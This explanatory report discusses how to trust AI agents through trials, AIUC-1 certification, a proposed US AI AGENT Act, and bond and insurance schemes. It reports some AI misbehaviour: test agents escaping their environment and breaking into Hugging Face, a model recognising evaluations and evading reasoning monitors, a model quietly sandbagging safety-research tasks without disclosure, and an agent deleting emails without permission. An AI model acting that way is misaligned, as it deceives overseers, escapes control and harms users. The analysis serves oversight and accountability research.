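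Some agents may have undergone tests that were never published. Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test the agents' behaviour themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies responded with substantive comments. The AI Agent Index website still lists the 2025 edition as current, so the counts are almost a year old and leave out OpenClaw, which became popular in January 2026.

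Most developers disclose so little that one developer's silence is weak evidence about it, just as a missing character (a written reference from an employer) was weak evidence about a servant after many employers had stopped writing them.

### Trial periods and staged access

A user can put an agent on probation, much as an employer does with a new worker. For the first two weeks, the agent might read email and write drafts but send nothing. The user could then let it email family members, and later let it pay three regular bills of up to £100 each.

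A short trial can reveal frequent mistakes but often misses rare ones. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 200, and the user gives it ten tasks a day for two weeks. The chance that it completes all 140 without a serious mistake is 0.995¹⁴⁰, or about 50%. The user should therefore widen the agent's access slowly, starting with actions that are easy to reverse.

A trial also has to resemble the real job, and Summer Yue's small test inbox didn't. She could have tried the agent on a full copy of her real inbox first, whereas a householder can't copy a house to try out a cleaner.

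Some products have checkpoints that make a trial easier. Staufer and colleagues found that three agents that work through typed commands ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as changing files. Four browser agents ask before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, and five agents offer a mode for watching critical actions live. Once the user had started a task, Comet carried it out without such approvals. The user still has to decide when to give an agent more freedom, even if its checkpoints are good.

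### How AIUC-1 certification works

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC raised $15 million from investors including a founder of Anthropic, and its founders came from Anthropic, the consultancy McKinsey and two AI safety organisations.

AIUC-1 is aimed at businesses. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* recommends it for companies whose agents deal with customers, have access to confidential data or handle critical work. A household might still benefit if its bank or email company required a certificate before letting an agent connect.

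The standard covers six areas, which Schellman, the first auditing firm accredited for it, lists as security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. An agent's developer goes through three main stages once it knows where it falls short:

1. AIUC helps the developer fix the gaps in its policies, working practices and software.
2. AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, these tests look for false statements, prompt injection, leaks of data, unsafe use of tools and harmful output, among other problems.
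3. An accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the developer meets the standard.

Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review the code, settings and logs of the agent that customers use. This makes the audit more thorough than one that covers only written policies. The British standards body BSI also offers audits, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

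An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, and keeping it requires new tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* from Fin, which sells a customer-service agent. Few licences for human workers require testing this often, and an electrician, for example, may pass an exam once and never take another.

A pass means that the auditor found that the developer met the standard, but some attacks may still have succeeded. Suppose one certified agent follows 1 in 100 planted instructions and another follows 1 in 10,000. Both have the same certificate, although the difference would matter a great deal to anyone who connects an agent to a bank account. Publishing the failure rates beside the certificate would reveal the difference, though it might also help attackers pick their targets.

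Separating the tester from the auditor only partly prevents conflicts of interest. Schellman does not advise the companies it audits, which reduces the temptation to approve its own work. But AIUC wrote the standard, helps developers prepare and then runs the technical tests itself, so it has an interest in seeing its customers pass. AIUC's plan to tie insurance to certificates could counter that interest, because an insurer loses money when an agent it has approved goes wrong.

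The best evidence for AIUC-1 would be a lower rate of serious incidents among certified agents than among similar uncertified ones. Companies would have to record incidents in the same way to make that comparison possible. In a proposal along these lines to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC suggested classifying each AI failure by its source, its consequences and the safeguard that prevented or limited the loss. Stricter licences for tradespeople raised prices without making customers noticeably happier, so it would be sensible to collect this evidence before any government makes certificates compulsory.

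Certified companies can show an AIUC-1 badge on their entry in a private registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance. A bill in the US Senate would create a government register.

### The US AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and asked companies, experts and the public for comments in his press release (Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes four main parts of the introduced bill: a right to use an agent, a duty on websites to let agents in, duties of loyalty and care, and a register kept by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The details below follow the June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

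Anyone who uses a large online platform could appoint a **custodial user agent**, software that the user has expressly authorised to deal with the platform. The authorisation has to be documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform counts as large if it has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Large platforms would have to provide an interface through which the agent could shop, post or change settings on the same terms as the user.

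The agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent used this interface. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet the requirements (**self-attestation**). The FTC or a private certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* suggests that someone would check each provider before listing it, but the draft doesn't clearly require this. If self-attestation is enough for access, an agent could handle people's accounts for almost six months before anyone evaluated its provider's registration.

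The definition of a provider also includes a user who runs an agent for themselves. Someone running OpenClaw on a home computer would therefore have to register with a federal agency before the agent could use a large shop's interface. That seems a lot to ask of one person, though a simple online form might make it manageable.

The FTC could recognise private certifiers that publish standards at least as strict as the Act's duties and assess agents periodically. Certification would create a **rebuttable presumption** of compliance, meaning that if the FTC accused a certified provider of breaking its duties, the provider would count as compliant unless the evidence showed otherwise. This would reward providers for getting certified, much as negligent-hiring law rewards employers who make proper inquiries. It would also give bad providers a reason to seek out lenient certifiers.

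The draft partly guards against that by barring any single provider or platform from owning or controlling a certifier, or supplying most of its revenue. But a certifier with three clients that each supply a third of its revenue would qualify, even though it could hardly afford to lose any of them.

The agent's duties closely resemble those of a person who manages someone else's money:

| Duty | What the draft requires | Example of a breach |
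|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent must not benefit at the user's expense, and nobody may use the user's data for advertising or sale | It buys the dearer of two identical kettles because the shop pays its provider a commission |
| Care | It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person | It books a flight for the wrong month |
| Obedience | It must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and must not pass the job to another company's agent without permission | It sends an email that the user had asked only to see in draft |
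| Account | It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request | It can't show which payments it made last month |

A user could not waive these duties by accepting a provider's terms of service. But the duty of loyalty is looser than the trustee's in *Keech v Sandford*, because the draft forbids a benefit only if it harms the user. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* explains that a provider might earn commissions from shops, as long as the agent didn't put those commissions ahead of the user's interests.

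A provider would have to take reasonable measures to keep its agents within their duties. The FTC could remove it from the register for violations, which would end its right to use the platforms' interfaces. The draft holds a provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, so it is unclear whether a single disastrous mistake would be enough. The FTC could also impose fines and would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault that exposed 10,000 users' inboxes would count as 10,000 violations.

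Platforms could refuse an agent that was unregistered or repeatedly involved in fraud, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. They could also set security standards. A platform that refused an agent under those standards would have to report its reasons to the FTC, and the provider could appeal.

### Arguments over the Act

In *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), Senator Mark Warner mainly argues that a few large companies could come to dominate the market unless start-ups' agents can reach the same websites. He also thinks an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner".

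Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, sees the same promise. Without such a law, platforms could offer assistants that secretly work for the platform. Her example in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) is Amazon, which the law would require to let customers bring their own shopping agents and to make its own assistant, Alexa, act in the customer's interest. An independent agent could also find better deals and avoid web pages designed to trick people into spending more.

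Warner expects the register to keep out malicious software that pretends to help its users. His example is "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app linked to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy notorious for misusing Facebook users' data. The example shows the weakness of self-attestation, because a dishonest developer can claim to behave well as easily as an honest one. The register would have kept the app out only if somebody had examined it first or the threat of fines had deterred its developer.

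Goodman doubts that the technology is ready. The Act relies on records to show whether an agent was loyal, but a list of actions doesn't show why the agent chose them, and current agents can't give a reliable account of their reasons. When several agents work together, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. She doesn't think these problems rule out the Act, because a law can push companies to develop better auditing methods if the institutions behind it are strong enough.

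An agent's loyalty is also hard to define when the shopper wants a low price, good quality and decent working conditions all at once. Suppose an agent buys a £60 coat from its provider's business partner when a similar one costs £45 elsewhere. It may have wrongly guessed that the shopper cares about how the coat was made, or it may have favoured the partner. Goodman warns that such an honest mistake may be hard to tell from self-dealing.

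Her political objection is that the FTC has become less independent. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. An administration could pressure the FTC to register its friends and remove its critics from the register. Recognising several private certifiers would reduce this risk a little, though the FTC would choose them too.

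Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that giving agents guaranteed access could create new ways to attack a platform. It adds that the bill doesn't deal with an agent that controls the user's own browser and visits a website as if it were the user. Budgeting services did much the same when they logged in with customers' passwords. If registration is expensive or slow, some providers will probably keep working through users' browsers.

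A platform may not notice that a customer is an unregistered AI agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, while 6 presented themselves as ordinary browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify where they came from. A register works much better if unregistered agents can't pass for human customers.

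On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Warner cited the attack when he presented his AI bills. The attack is a good argument for security testing, but the AI AGENT Act would probably not have covered those agents, because they were not acting for customers on a shopping site. The bill also does not specify who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake.

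The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill is not law, and it will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Updates, recognised tests and uneven conduct

A cleaner's reference is useful because the person who arrives is the same one the last employer described. An AI agent, however, can change overnight while keeping its name and icon. Its provider may switch to a new model, rewrite its standing instructions or give it new tools, and the user may install an add-on. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot, which sells agents to businesses, selects the model automatically. Its customers may therefore not know which model they are using.

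An update can make an agent safer, as the move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 did in the *INFUSE* tests. A report on GPT-5 would have understated the newer model's safety, but the next update could just as well make the agent less safe.

If agents are tested every three months and a provider releases an update at a random point between two tests, customers will use the new version for six or seven weeks on average before the next test. A certificate could instead name the exact version and lapse when anything important changes. A full audit after every small update would be expensive, but certifiers could repeat only the automated tests after each update and keep the audit annual.

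A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If a householder leaves a £20 note on the floor to test a new cleaner, and the cleaner guesses why it is there, handing it back proves very little. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

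Good test results are less convincing when a model recognises the tests, though recognition doesn't prove that it behaves worse elsewhere. Suppose an agent would do something harmful in 2% of real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, its chance of passing 300 of them without a failure is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If it instead recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, its failure rate in testing falls to 0.2% and its chance of passing all 300 rises to 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%, even though it would still do something harmful in 2% of real tasks.

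Testers can make a test harder for an agent to recognise by using realistic accounts and messages. They can also check records of real work, as the AIUC-1 auditors do with logs. The agent then has no test to recognise, but the testers have to read some customers' private business.

Good conduct on one kind of task may not carry over to another. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as AI capabilities research. Its responses did not disclose the underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

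The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. A worker who refuses a job is much easier to manage than one who quietly does it badly, because the employer can find someone else.

A tester who used only one version of the tasks would have misjudged how the model did on the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the versions, so testing both on that model would not have predicted the problem in GPT-6 Astra. These were research tasks, so the result doesn't show that an agent would neglect a household's bills.

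### Testing the same copy thousands of times

Despite these problems, testers can learn things about software that no employer could learn about a cleaner. They can give an agent a fake inbox and a fake bank account and let it make mistakes without harming anyone. They can run the same task a thousand times with small changes in wording. After an update, they can repeat the old tests and see which results have changed.

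Running thousands of tests on an agent makes rare failures much easier to find. A cleaner who steals on one visit in 50 could easily collect 40 good reviews. An agent that does something harmful in one task out of 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, as long as the tests are independent, resemble real work and aren't recognised as tests by the agent. A weekly cleaner would need almost 58 years to make 3,000 visits.

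Findings about one copy also apply to every other copy of the same version with the same tools and settings. A cleaning agency has to pay for a background check on each cleaner, because a check on one doesn't help it judge the next. If thorough tests of an agent cost $500,000 and the agent had a million users, they would cost 50 cents per user. That is far less than the $30 per applicant in the earlier cleaning agency example, and the agent would be examined much more closely than the applicant.

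Test results may not hold if an agent's tools or settings change. For example, tests of an agent that can only read email don't show how it will behave with a payment card. Testers can't try every combination of tools and settings that users might create, so they should concentrate on common ones and those that could do the most harm.

Nearly all the agents in the Index use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Staufer and colleagues point out that this lets evaluators concentrate on a few models, but it also means that if one model gets worse, many products can be affected at once. A user who finds a fault in one agent may therefore gain nothing by switching to another company's, because it could run on the same model.

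## Bonds and insurance for AI agents

Testing makes losses less likely, and a bond or an insurance policy could repay users for those that still happen. But an AI agent has no savings, job or family, so it is not obvious who would be more careful because of a bond.

### A trustee with no money of its own

In 1992 the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages money or property for another person's benefit. He imagined a gradual change in which a human trustee starts by taking a program's advice and later lets it make nearly all the decisions. Eventually, someone setting up a new trust leaves the human out.

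A trustee who breaks the rules has to repay the loss, but an AI would have nothing to repay it with, so Solum proposed insurance. He also considered the objection that an AI would lack the judgement to handle events the trust's terms don't cover. Insurance doesn't solve that problem, because someone must still decide whether the trustee acted properly before an insurer can pay.

The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo later proposed a **digital peculium**, named after the fund that capped a Roman master's liability for a slave's deals. The owner of a robot or program would set aside a sum for its transactions. Anyone who dealt with the robot or program would know how much money was available to cover its obligations, and one bad contract would not ruin the owner.

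Suppose a user sets aside $2,000 for a shopping agent, and it mistakenly orders $3,000 worth of furniture. The shop could claim at most $2,000, so her other savings would be safe. But the fund would not compensate her if the agent deleted her files, because the money in it is already hers. Somebody else has to put up the money to cover losses like that.

### Who has something to lose

A Roman slave could hope to buy his freedom with his peculium, the property his master let him manage, so he had a reason to look after it. An AI agent loses nothing when someone seizes a deposit held against its mistakes. The deposit can only influence the people who decide how to train the agent, which tools to give it and when to release an update, and most of them work for the provider.

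Suppose a provider pays the customer $500 each time its agent emails someone it shouldn't. This happens 100 times a year, so the provider pays $50,000. A program that holds suspicious emails for the user's approval would cost $20,000 a year and prevent 60 of these mistakes, saving $30,000 in claims. The provider has a good reason to buy it, unless an insurer pays all the claims for a fixed premium.

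A bond deters a company better than it deters a cleaner. Recourse, the surety's right to recover what it has paid, is worth little against someone with $500 in savings but may be worth a lot against a business with regular income. A start-up with a million users and little money could still be judgment-proof (unable to pay what it owes), in which case a deposit is much more useful than a right to sue.

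OpenClaw is harder to fit into this scheme because it is free software that people run on their own computers. There may be no company that earns enough from an individual user to justify posting a deposit.

### An insurer that stakes its own money

Hu and Chen (2026), in *Insured Agents*, propose that specialised insurers, which could themselves be AI agents, put up the money. Their design has four steps:

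1. An insurer examines an agent and deposits a stake, which a public registry links to the agent's identity. The agent's side pays a premium and may add a smaller deposit of its own.
2. The agent presents proof of its cover. Users can insist on a minimum amount or a particular insurer.
3. A user who suffers a loss files a claim, with evidence and a small bond. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can add a further bond, which the insurer must match, and take the dispute to a verifier.
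4. The verifier decides. If the claim is valid, the user receives compensation from the insurer's stake and possibly the agent's deposit. If not, the user loses the bond and pays the verifier's fee.

In return for its stake, the insurer gets access to the agent's private records. These might be stored in a sealed part of a computer's processor, which limits who can read them. The provider shows its records to one insurer it has chosen, without publishing its customers' emails. Penniman's surety companies similarly learned about a clerk's debts and habits in confidence.

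Several insurers could share the work of vetting an agent. One might test how easily a planted message fools it, while another checks that it can't spend more than a fixed amount. A third could rely on both results when deciding whether to cover the agent.

Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is stable under certain conditions. The insurer's stake must be at least as large as the user's loss. The agent's side must also lose more by misbehaving than it gains:

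deposit + value of future business > gain from misbehaving.

This condition omits the probability of detection, which the usual deterrence condition includes, because Hu and Chen assume that the user notices the loss and that the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose a provider could gain $1,000 by cheating a user, with a $500 deposit and $2,000 of future business at stake. If detection were certain, the provider would lose $2,500 by cheating, more than it would gain. With a 25% chance of detection, its expected loss falls to $625, which is less than the $1,000 gain.

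The proof also requires that users gain by pursuing valid claims. Hu and Chen write this condition as 2*L* + *B* > *F*, where *L* is the loss, *B* the insurer's bond and *F* the verifier's fee. This seems to count the loss twice. Suppose a user has lost $30, the bond is $10 and the fee is $60. Their calculation assumes that she pays the fee even when she wins, so she would receive $40, pay $60 and do better to drop the claim. Under their condition, she would pursue it, since $70 exceeds $60. The correct condition is *L* + *B* > *F*. Many small household losses would not meet it unless the fee were very low.

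The proof covers only deliberate misconduct, but many of the losses that worry users come from honest mistakes or prompt injection. The insurer could still pay for these losses, but they involve no calculated gain for a penalty to outweigh. Hu and Chen support the design in *Insured Agents* with a mathematical argument and did not test it on working agents.

### Escrow and collateral for a single job

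*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for when money changes hands during a job. If a user asks for a set of slides, the main risk is paying for bad work. A neutral party can hold the fee in **escrow** until an evaluator approves the slides. Escrow is not enough for a job such as trading shares, because the agent needs the user's money before anyone can judge the result. For these jobs the standard adds an insurer, and often **collateral**, which is money the service provider can lose if the job fails.

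In their example, a user named Andy wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars:

1. Andy's assistant and an exchange service agree on the job, the deadline and a $2 fee, and both sign.
2. The fee goes into escrow.
3. The insurer asks Andy for a premium of 20 cents and the service for $1 of collateral.
4. Once both have paid, the system releases Andy's $10. The service exchanges it and submits the bank's receipt.
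5. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If all is well, the service receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If the job failed in a way that the policy covers, Andy gets back the fee and can claim his loss up to the policy's limit, and the service may forfeit the collateral.

If Andy declines the premium or the service refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if he accepts the whole risk. The prices are illustrative, since nobody would pay $2.20 to exchange $10.

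In their simulation, Hua, Peng and colleagues set the premium by the formula

premium = *p* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + λ),

where *p* is the chance of failure as the insurer estimates it, *M* the user's money, *D* the collateral and λ the insurer's margin for costs and profit. Suppose a job puts $1,000 at risk, with $400 of collateral and a 5% chance of failure. The insurer's expected loss is 5% of $600, or $30. With a 20% margin, the premium is $36.

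The simulation used 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. These numbers were invented to test how the rules behave, not to estimate how often real agents fail. When the insurer judged the risks perfectly and charged no margin, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. When the margin doubled the premium, they bought cover for only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. These reductions don't count the premiums users paid, so users saved less than the figures suggest.

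The simulated insurer finished $1,412 in debt without a margin and $3,419 ahead with a 10% margin. Hua, Peng and colleagues conclude that the insurer needs a margin to stay solvent. Under their rules, however, a premium equal to the expected loss breaks even on average, so the debt was bad luck. A real insurer still needs a margin to survive bad luck and pay its staff.

Misjudging risk did far more damage. When the insurer failed to recognise any risk, it charged nothing, users took cover for 82% of jobs, and the insurer lost $67,483. Cover was most popular when the insurer was heading for bankruptcy, so high uptake is poor evidence that an insurance scheme is sound.

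Across the range of margins, there were also 12–23% fewer failures with the insurer than without it, mostly because some services refused to post collateral and their jobs never went ahead. The collateral requirement therefore also blocked some jobs that would have gone well.

### Promises that pay out automatically

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a working system and tested it. Despite the name, it needs no insurer, because the provider puts up its own money. It works as follows:

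1. The provider registers a promise that software can check, such as that its email assistant will write only to people on a list. It fixes a payout for each proven claim and deposits a reserve. A blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter, holds the money and the terms.
2. While the agent works, separate software records its actions. After each one, it sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the whole record so far.
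3. A user who notices a broken promise files a claim and posts a small bond.
4. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. The verifier checks it against the fingerprints and runs the rule.
5. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If not, the provider keeps the bond.

A provider that withholds or alters the record loses the claim. This protects the user much better than a house-cleaning bond, where the client has to prove that the cleaner took a missing bracelet. In one trial, the researchers had the agent break a promise and then deleted the action from the provider's records. The claim succeeded only with the user's copy of the fingerprint.

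They also ran the system on agents' records from three collections of test tasks, to see how often it caught a run in which the agent had broken a rule. They then improved the record-keeping in two of the collections and tried again:

| Test | Runs with a violation | Caught with ordinary records | Caught with better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not retested |
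| Customer service | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| Office work | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The total in the last column counts the first test's original result again. The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of tests, because the system did much worse on customer service than on planted instructions. An order to send money to a stranger leaves a clear record of the recipient, but a customer's consent to cancel an order may exist only as a sentence in a conversation, which a simple rule can't interpret. The better records included a formal approval step, which made many more violations detectable.

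With the better records, the system also raised false alarms in 22 of the 298 runs without a violation (7.4%). In one, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The system counted the email as a violation because her address was not on the formal list.

False alarms could be expensive if violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a promise in 1% of 10,000 sessions. At the measured rates, the system would catch about 80 of the 100 violations and raise about 730 false alarms in the remaining 9,900 sessions. If users claimed after every alarm, the provider would pay about nine mistaken claims for every genuine one. The system's false alarm rate on ordinary tasks might be quite different, but a provider would want to know it before depositing any money.

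The running costs are far lower than the cost of a lawsuit. Recording adds less than a tenth of a second to each action and costs under one cent per session. In trials on a live blockchain, the fees for filing a claim and issuing a verdict totaled less than a cent, although a real verifier would also charge for its work.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues considered whether the system could have helped Summer Yue, whose OpenClaw agent deleted emails after losing her instruction to ask first. The system could have identified each deletion as a violation if the software had formally recorded what she permitted and the agent had used an ordinary delete function. If the agent had used a general-purpose command line instead, the system could have identified the command as unapproved, but not which emails it deleted. In either case, she would have received a fixed payout, but the system would not have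 restored her emails.

A dishonest provider could also trigger violations in its own sessions and pay the reserve back to itself before real users make claims. Users can check the reserve before they start a session, but it might be gone by the time they need it.

If software can tell from a record that an email went to someone who wasn't on the list, it can usually check the address before sending and block the email, which is better for the user than receiving $500 afterwards. The deposit is still useful because most users can't inspect a provider's software. A provider can afford to promise a large payout if it blocks unlisted addresses, but would soon lose its deposit if it doesn't.

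### One faulty update and a thousand claims

Suppose a provider promises $500 for each violation and deposits a reserve of $10,000, enough for 20 claims. A faulty update then makes the agent email strangers on behalf of 1,000 users. The provider owes $500,000, but the reserve covers only 2% of that. In Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' system, the first 20 people to claim would get the full $500, and the other 980 would wait until somebody added money. Sharing the reserve equally would give each user $10.

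The companies that sold bonds on Victorian clerks rarely faced anything like this. A clerk in Bristol who stole from the till did not cause clerks in Leeds and York to steal on the same day. A financial panic might tempt several at once, but not all of them. The comparison below uses the same average number of claims for separate mistakes and for a shared fault:

| | Separate mistakes | One shared fault |
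|---|---|---|
| Risk in a year | Each of 1,000 users has a 1% chance of a loss | A 1% chance that all 1,000 users have a loss |
| Average claims per year | 10 | 10 |
| Average cost per year | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Claims that a $10,000 reserve pays in a bad year | Nearly all | 20 out of 1,000 |

If the mistakes are separate, the reserve would be enough in more than 99% of years and fall only slightly short in the rest. A shared fault can produce the same average loss, but the provider then needs $500,000, or 50 times the reserve, to be sure of paying everyone. Somebody has to keep that money set aside every year, and users will end up paying the cost of doing so.

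A provider can reduce the problem by releasing updates gradually. If it gives an update to 20 users for a week and a fault appears in that time, the reserve can pay them all. Gradual release doesn't work against an attacker who sends the same planted message to everyone on the same morning.

Insurers worry about shared faults on a much larger scale, because unrelated products often run on the same model. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford to have one AI provider's mistake turn into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Insuring many customers doesn't spread that risk if they all depend on the same model.

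CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for the largest AI losses, as it did for nuclear accidents in 1957 and terrorism in 2002. A backstop would make victims more likely to be paid, but it would also move part of the loss from AI companies and their insurers to taxpayers, so the companies would have less reason to prevent such losses.

### What insurers sell

Several insurers now sell cover for AI, almost all of it to businesses. CSIS describes most of the products below. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports the newest one, from November:

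| Seller | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents, up to $50 million per customer |
| Armilla AI | AI that performs badly or makes false statements, and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer |
| Munich Re | An AI system that misses an agreed accuracy target |
| Testudo | Legal claims over businesses' use of generative AI |
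| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, misuse of others' material and breaches of EU AI law, for companies with their own models |
| Cowbell | Small firms' liability for AI agents in cases that ordinary policies leave out |

AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, insures the voice-software company ElevenLabs. Neely, a consultant, reports in a September note, *AIUC $40m* (2026), that AIUC has raised $40 million from investors. New firms are still entering the market, including Harbor, which launched in October (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026).

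These limits are large compared with a household's losses but small compared with what an AI company could owe. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in insurance for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

A household that wants to insure itself has few options. Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026) describes a British policy that covers theft of a robot, damage, liability and malfunctions. The policy would not cover someone whose AI email assistant sends a confidential letter to the wrong person.

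### What ordinary policies now exclude

Most existing business policies contain no terms about AI, but insurers may still have to pay for AI losses that they never considered when they set the premium. They call this **silent cover**. AIUC, working with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated in a July 2026 report cited by CSIS that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

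Insurers have started to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. Insurers can attach it to a **commercial general liability** policy, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. According to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), the exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, when they arise from generative AI. By April, five large insurers, including Chubb and AIG, had filed to use this wording or their own version.

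By the middle of the year, a review of filings had found 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) adds that no state-approved product had replaced the lost cover. The count comes from insurers' filings with regulators, so it can't show how many customers' policies contain an exclusion. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use the one it had filed.

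Some exclusions are worded very broadly. CSIS quotes one proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A cleaning company could lose its cover if a client's lawyer claimed that AI scheduling software contributed to an accident, even if the company had never used any. Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

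These exclusions matter less for many of the losses an email or payment agent is likely to cause, because general liability insurance mainly covers injuries and physical damage. It often wouldn't have paid for a mistaken bank transfer anyway. A business usually needs crime insurance for stolen money, and CSIS notes that most businesses don't have it. Crime insurance also mostly covers dishonest employees, whereas an AI agent is probably not an employee and a mistaken payment is not dishonest.

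Cyber insurance, which covers hacking and computer failures, fits AI agents better but also has gaps. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) explains that most cyber policies are written for a particular security event, such as someone breaking into a server. An agent can pay the wrong supplier without any break-in. Insurers including QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording.

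Premiums and claims would show how much risk insurers see in AI agents, but *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) reports that public loss data remain limited. The closest figure to a price comes from a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, cited by CSIS, in which more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. That may overstate demand, because people often say they would pay for things they never buy, and an insurance industry think tank published the survey.

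### Insurers as private regulators

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that insurers act as private regulators because they profit from reducing risk. Lower risk lets them offer lower premiums and win customers, and once they have sold a policy, they keep whatever they don't pay out in claims. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and install devices that record how people drive. According to CSIS, fire insurers founded the body that still writes many of America's fire-safety codes.

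An insurer could treat AI agents the same way. It might refuse to cover an agent that can send money without the user's confirmation, or charge less for one with a spending limit. It could change these conditions at the next renewal, whereas a new law can take years.

People on both sides of this argument cite cyber insurance. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, says that applicants for cyber cover must fill in long questionnaires about their security and that those with good safeguards pay lower premiums. CSIS, however, reports that the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have encouraged ransomware by routinely reimbursing ransom payments.

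Both descriptions could be accurate, because a long questionnaire improves security only if somebody checks the answers. The sceptics have the stronger case because they looked at what insurers enforced as well as what they asked. But checking may be cheaper for AI agents than for office networks, which differ from company to company, because one set of tests applies to every customer who uses the same version of an agent with the same settings. That similarity also makes those customers more likely to suffer losses at the same time.

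Setting a fair premium is harder. Suppose an insurer covers 200 agents for a year and receives no claims. If each agent had a 1.5% chance of causing a claim that year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no claims at all, so the insurer can't rule out a risk that high. The next update to the agents may also change the risk and make this evidence out of date.

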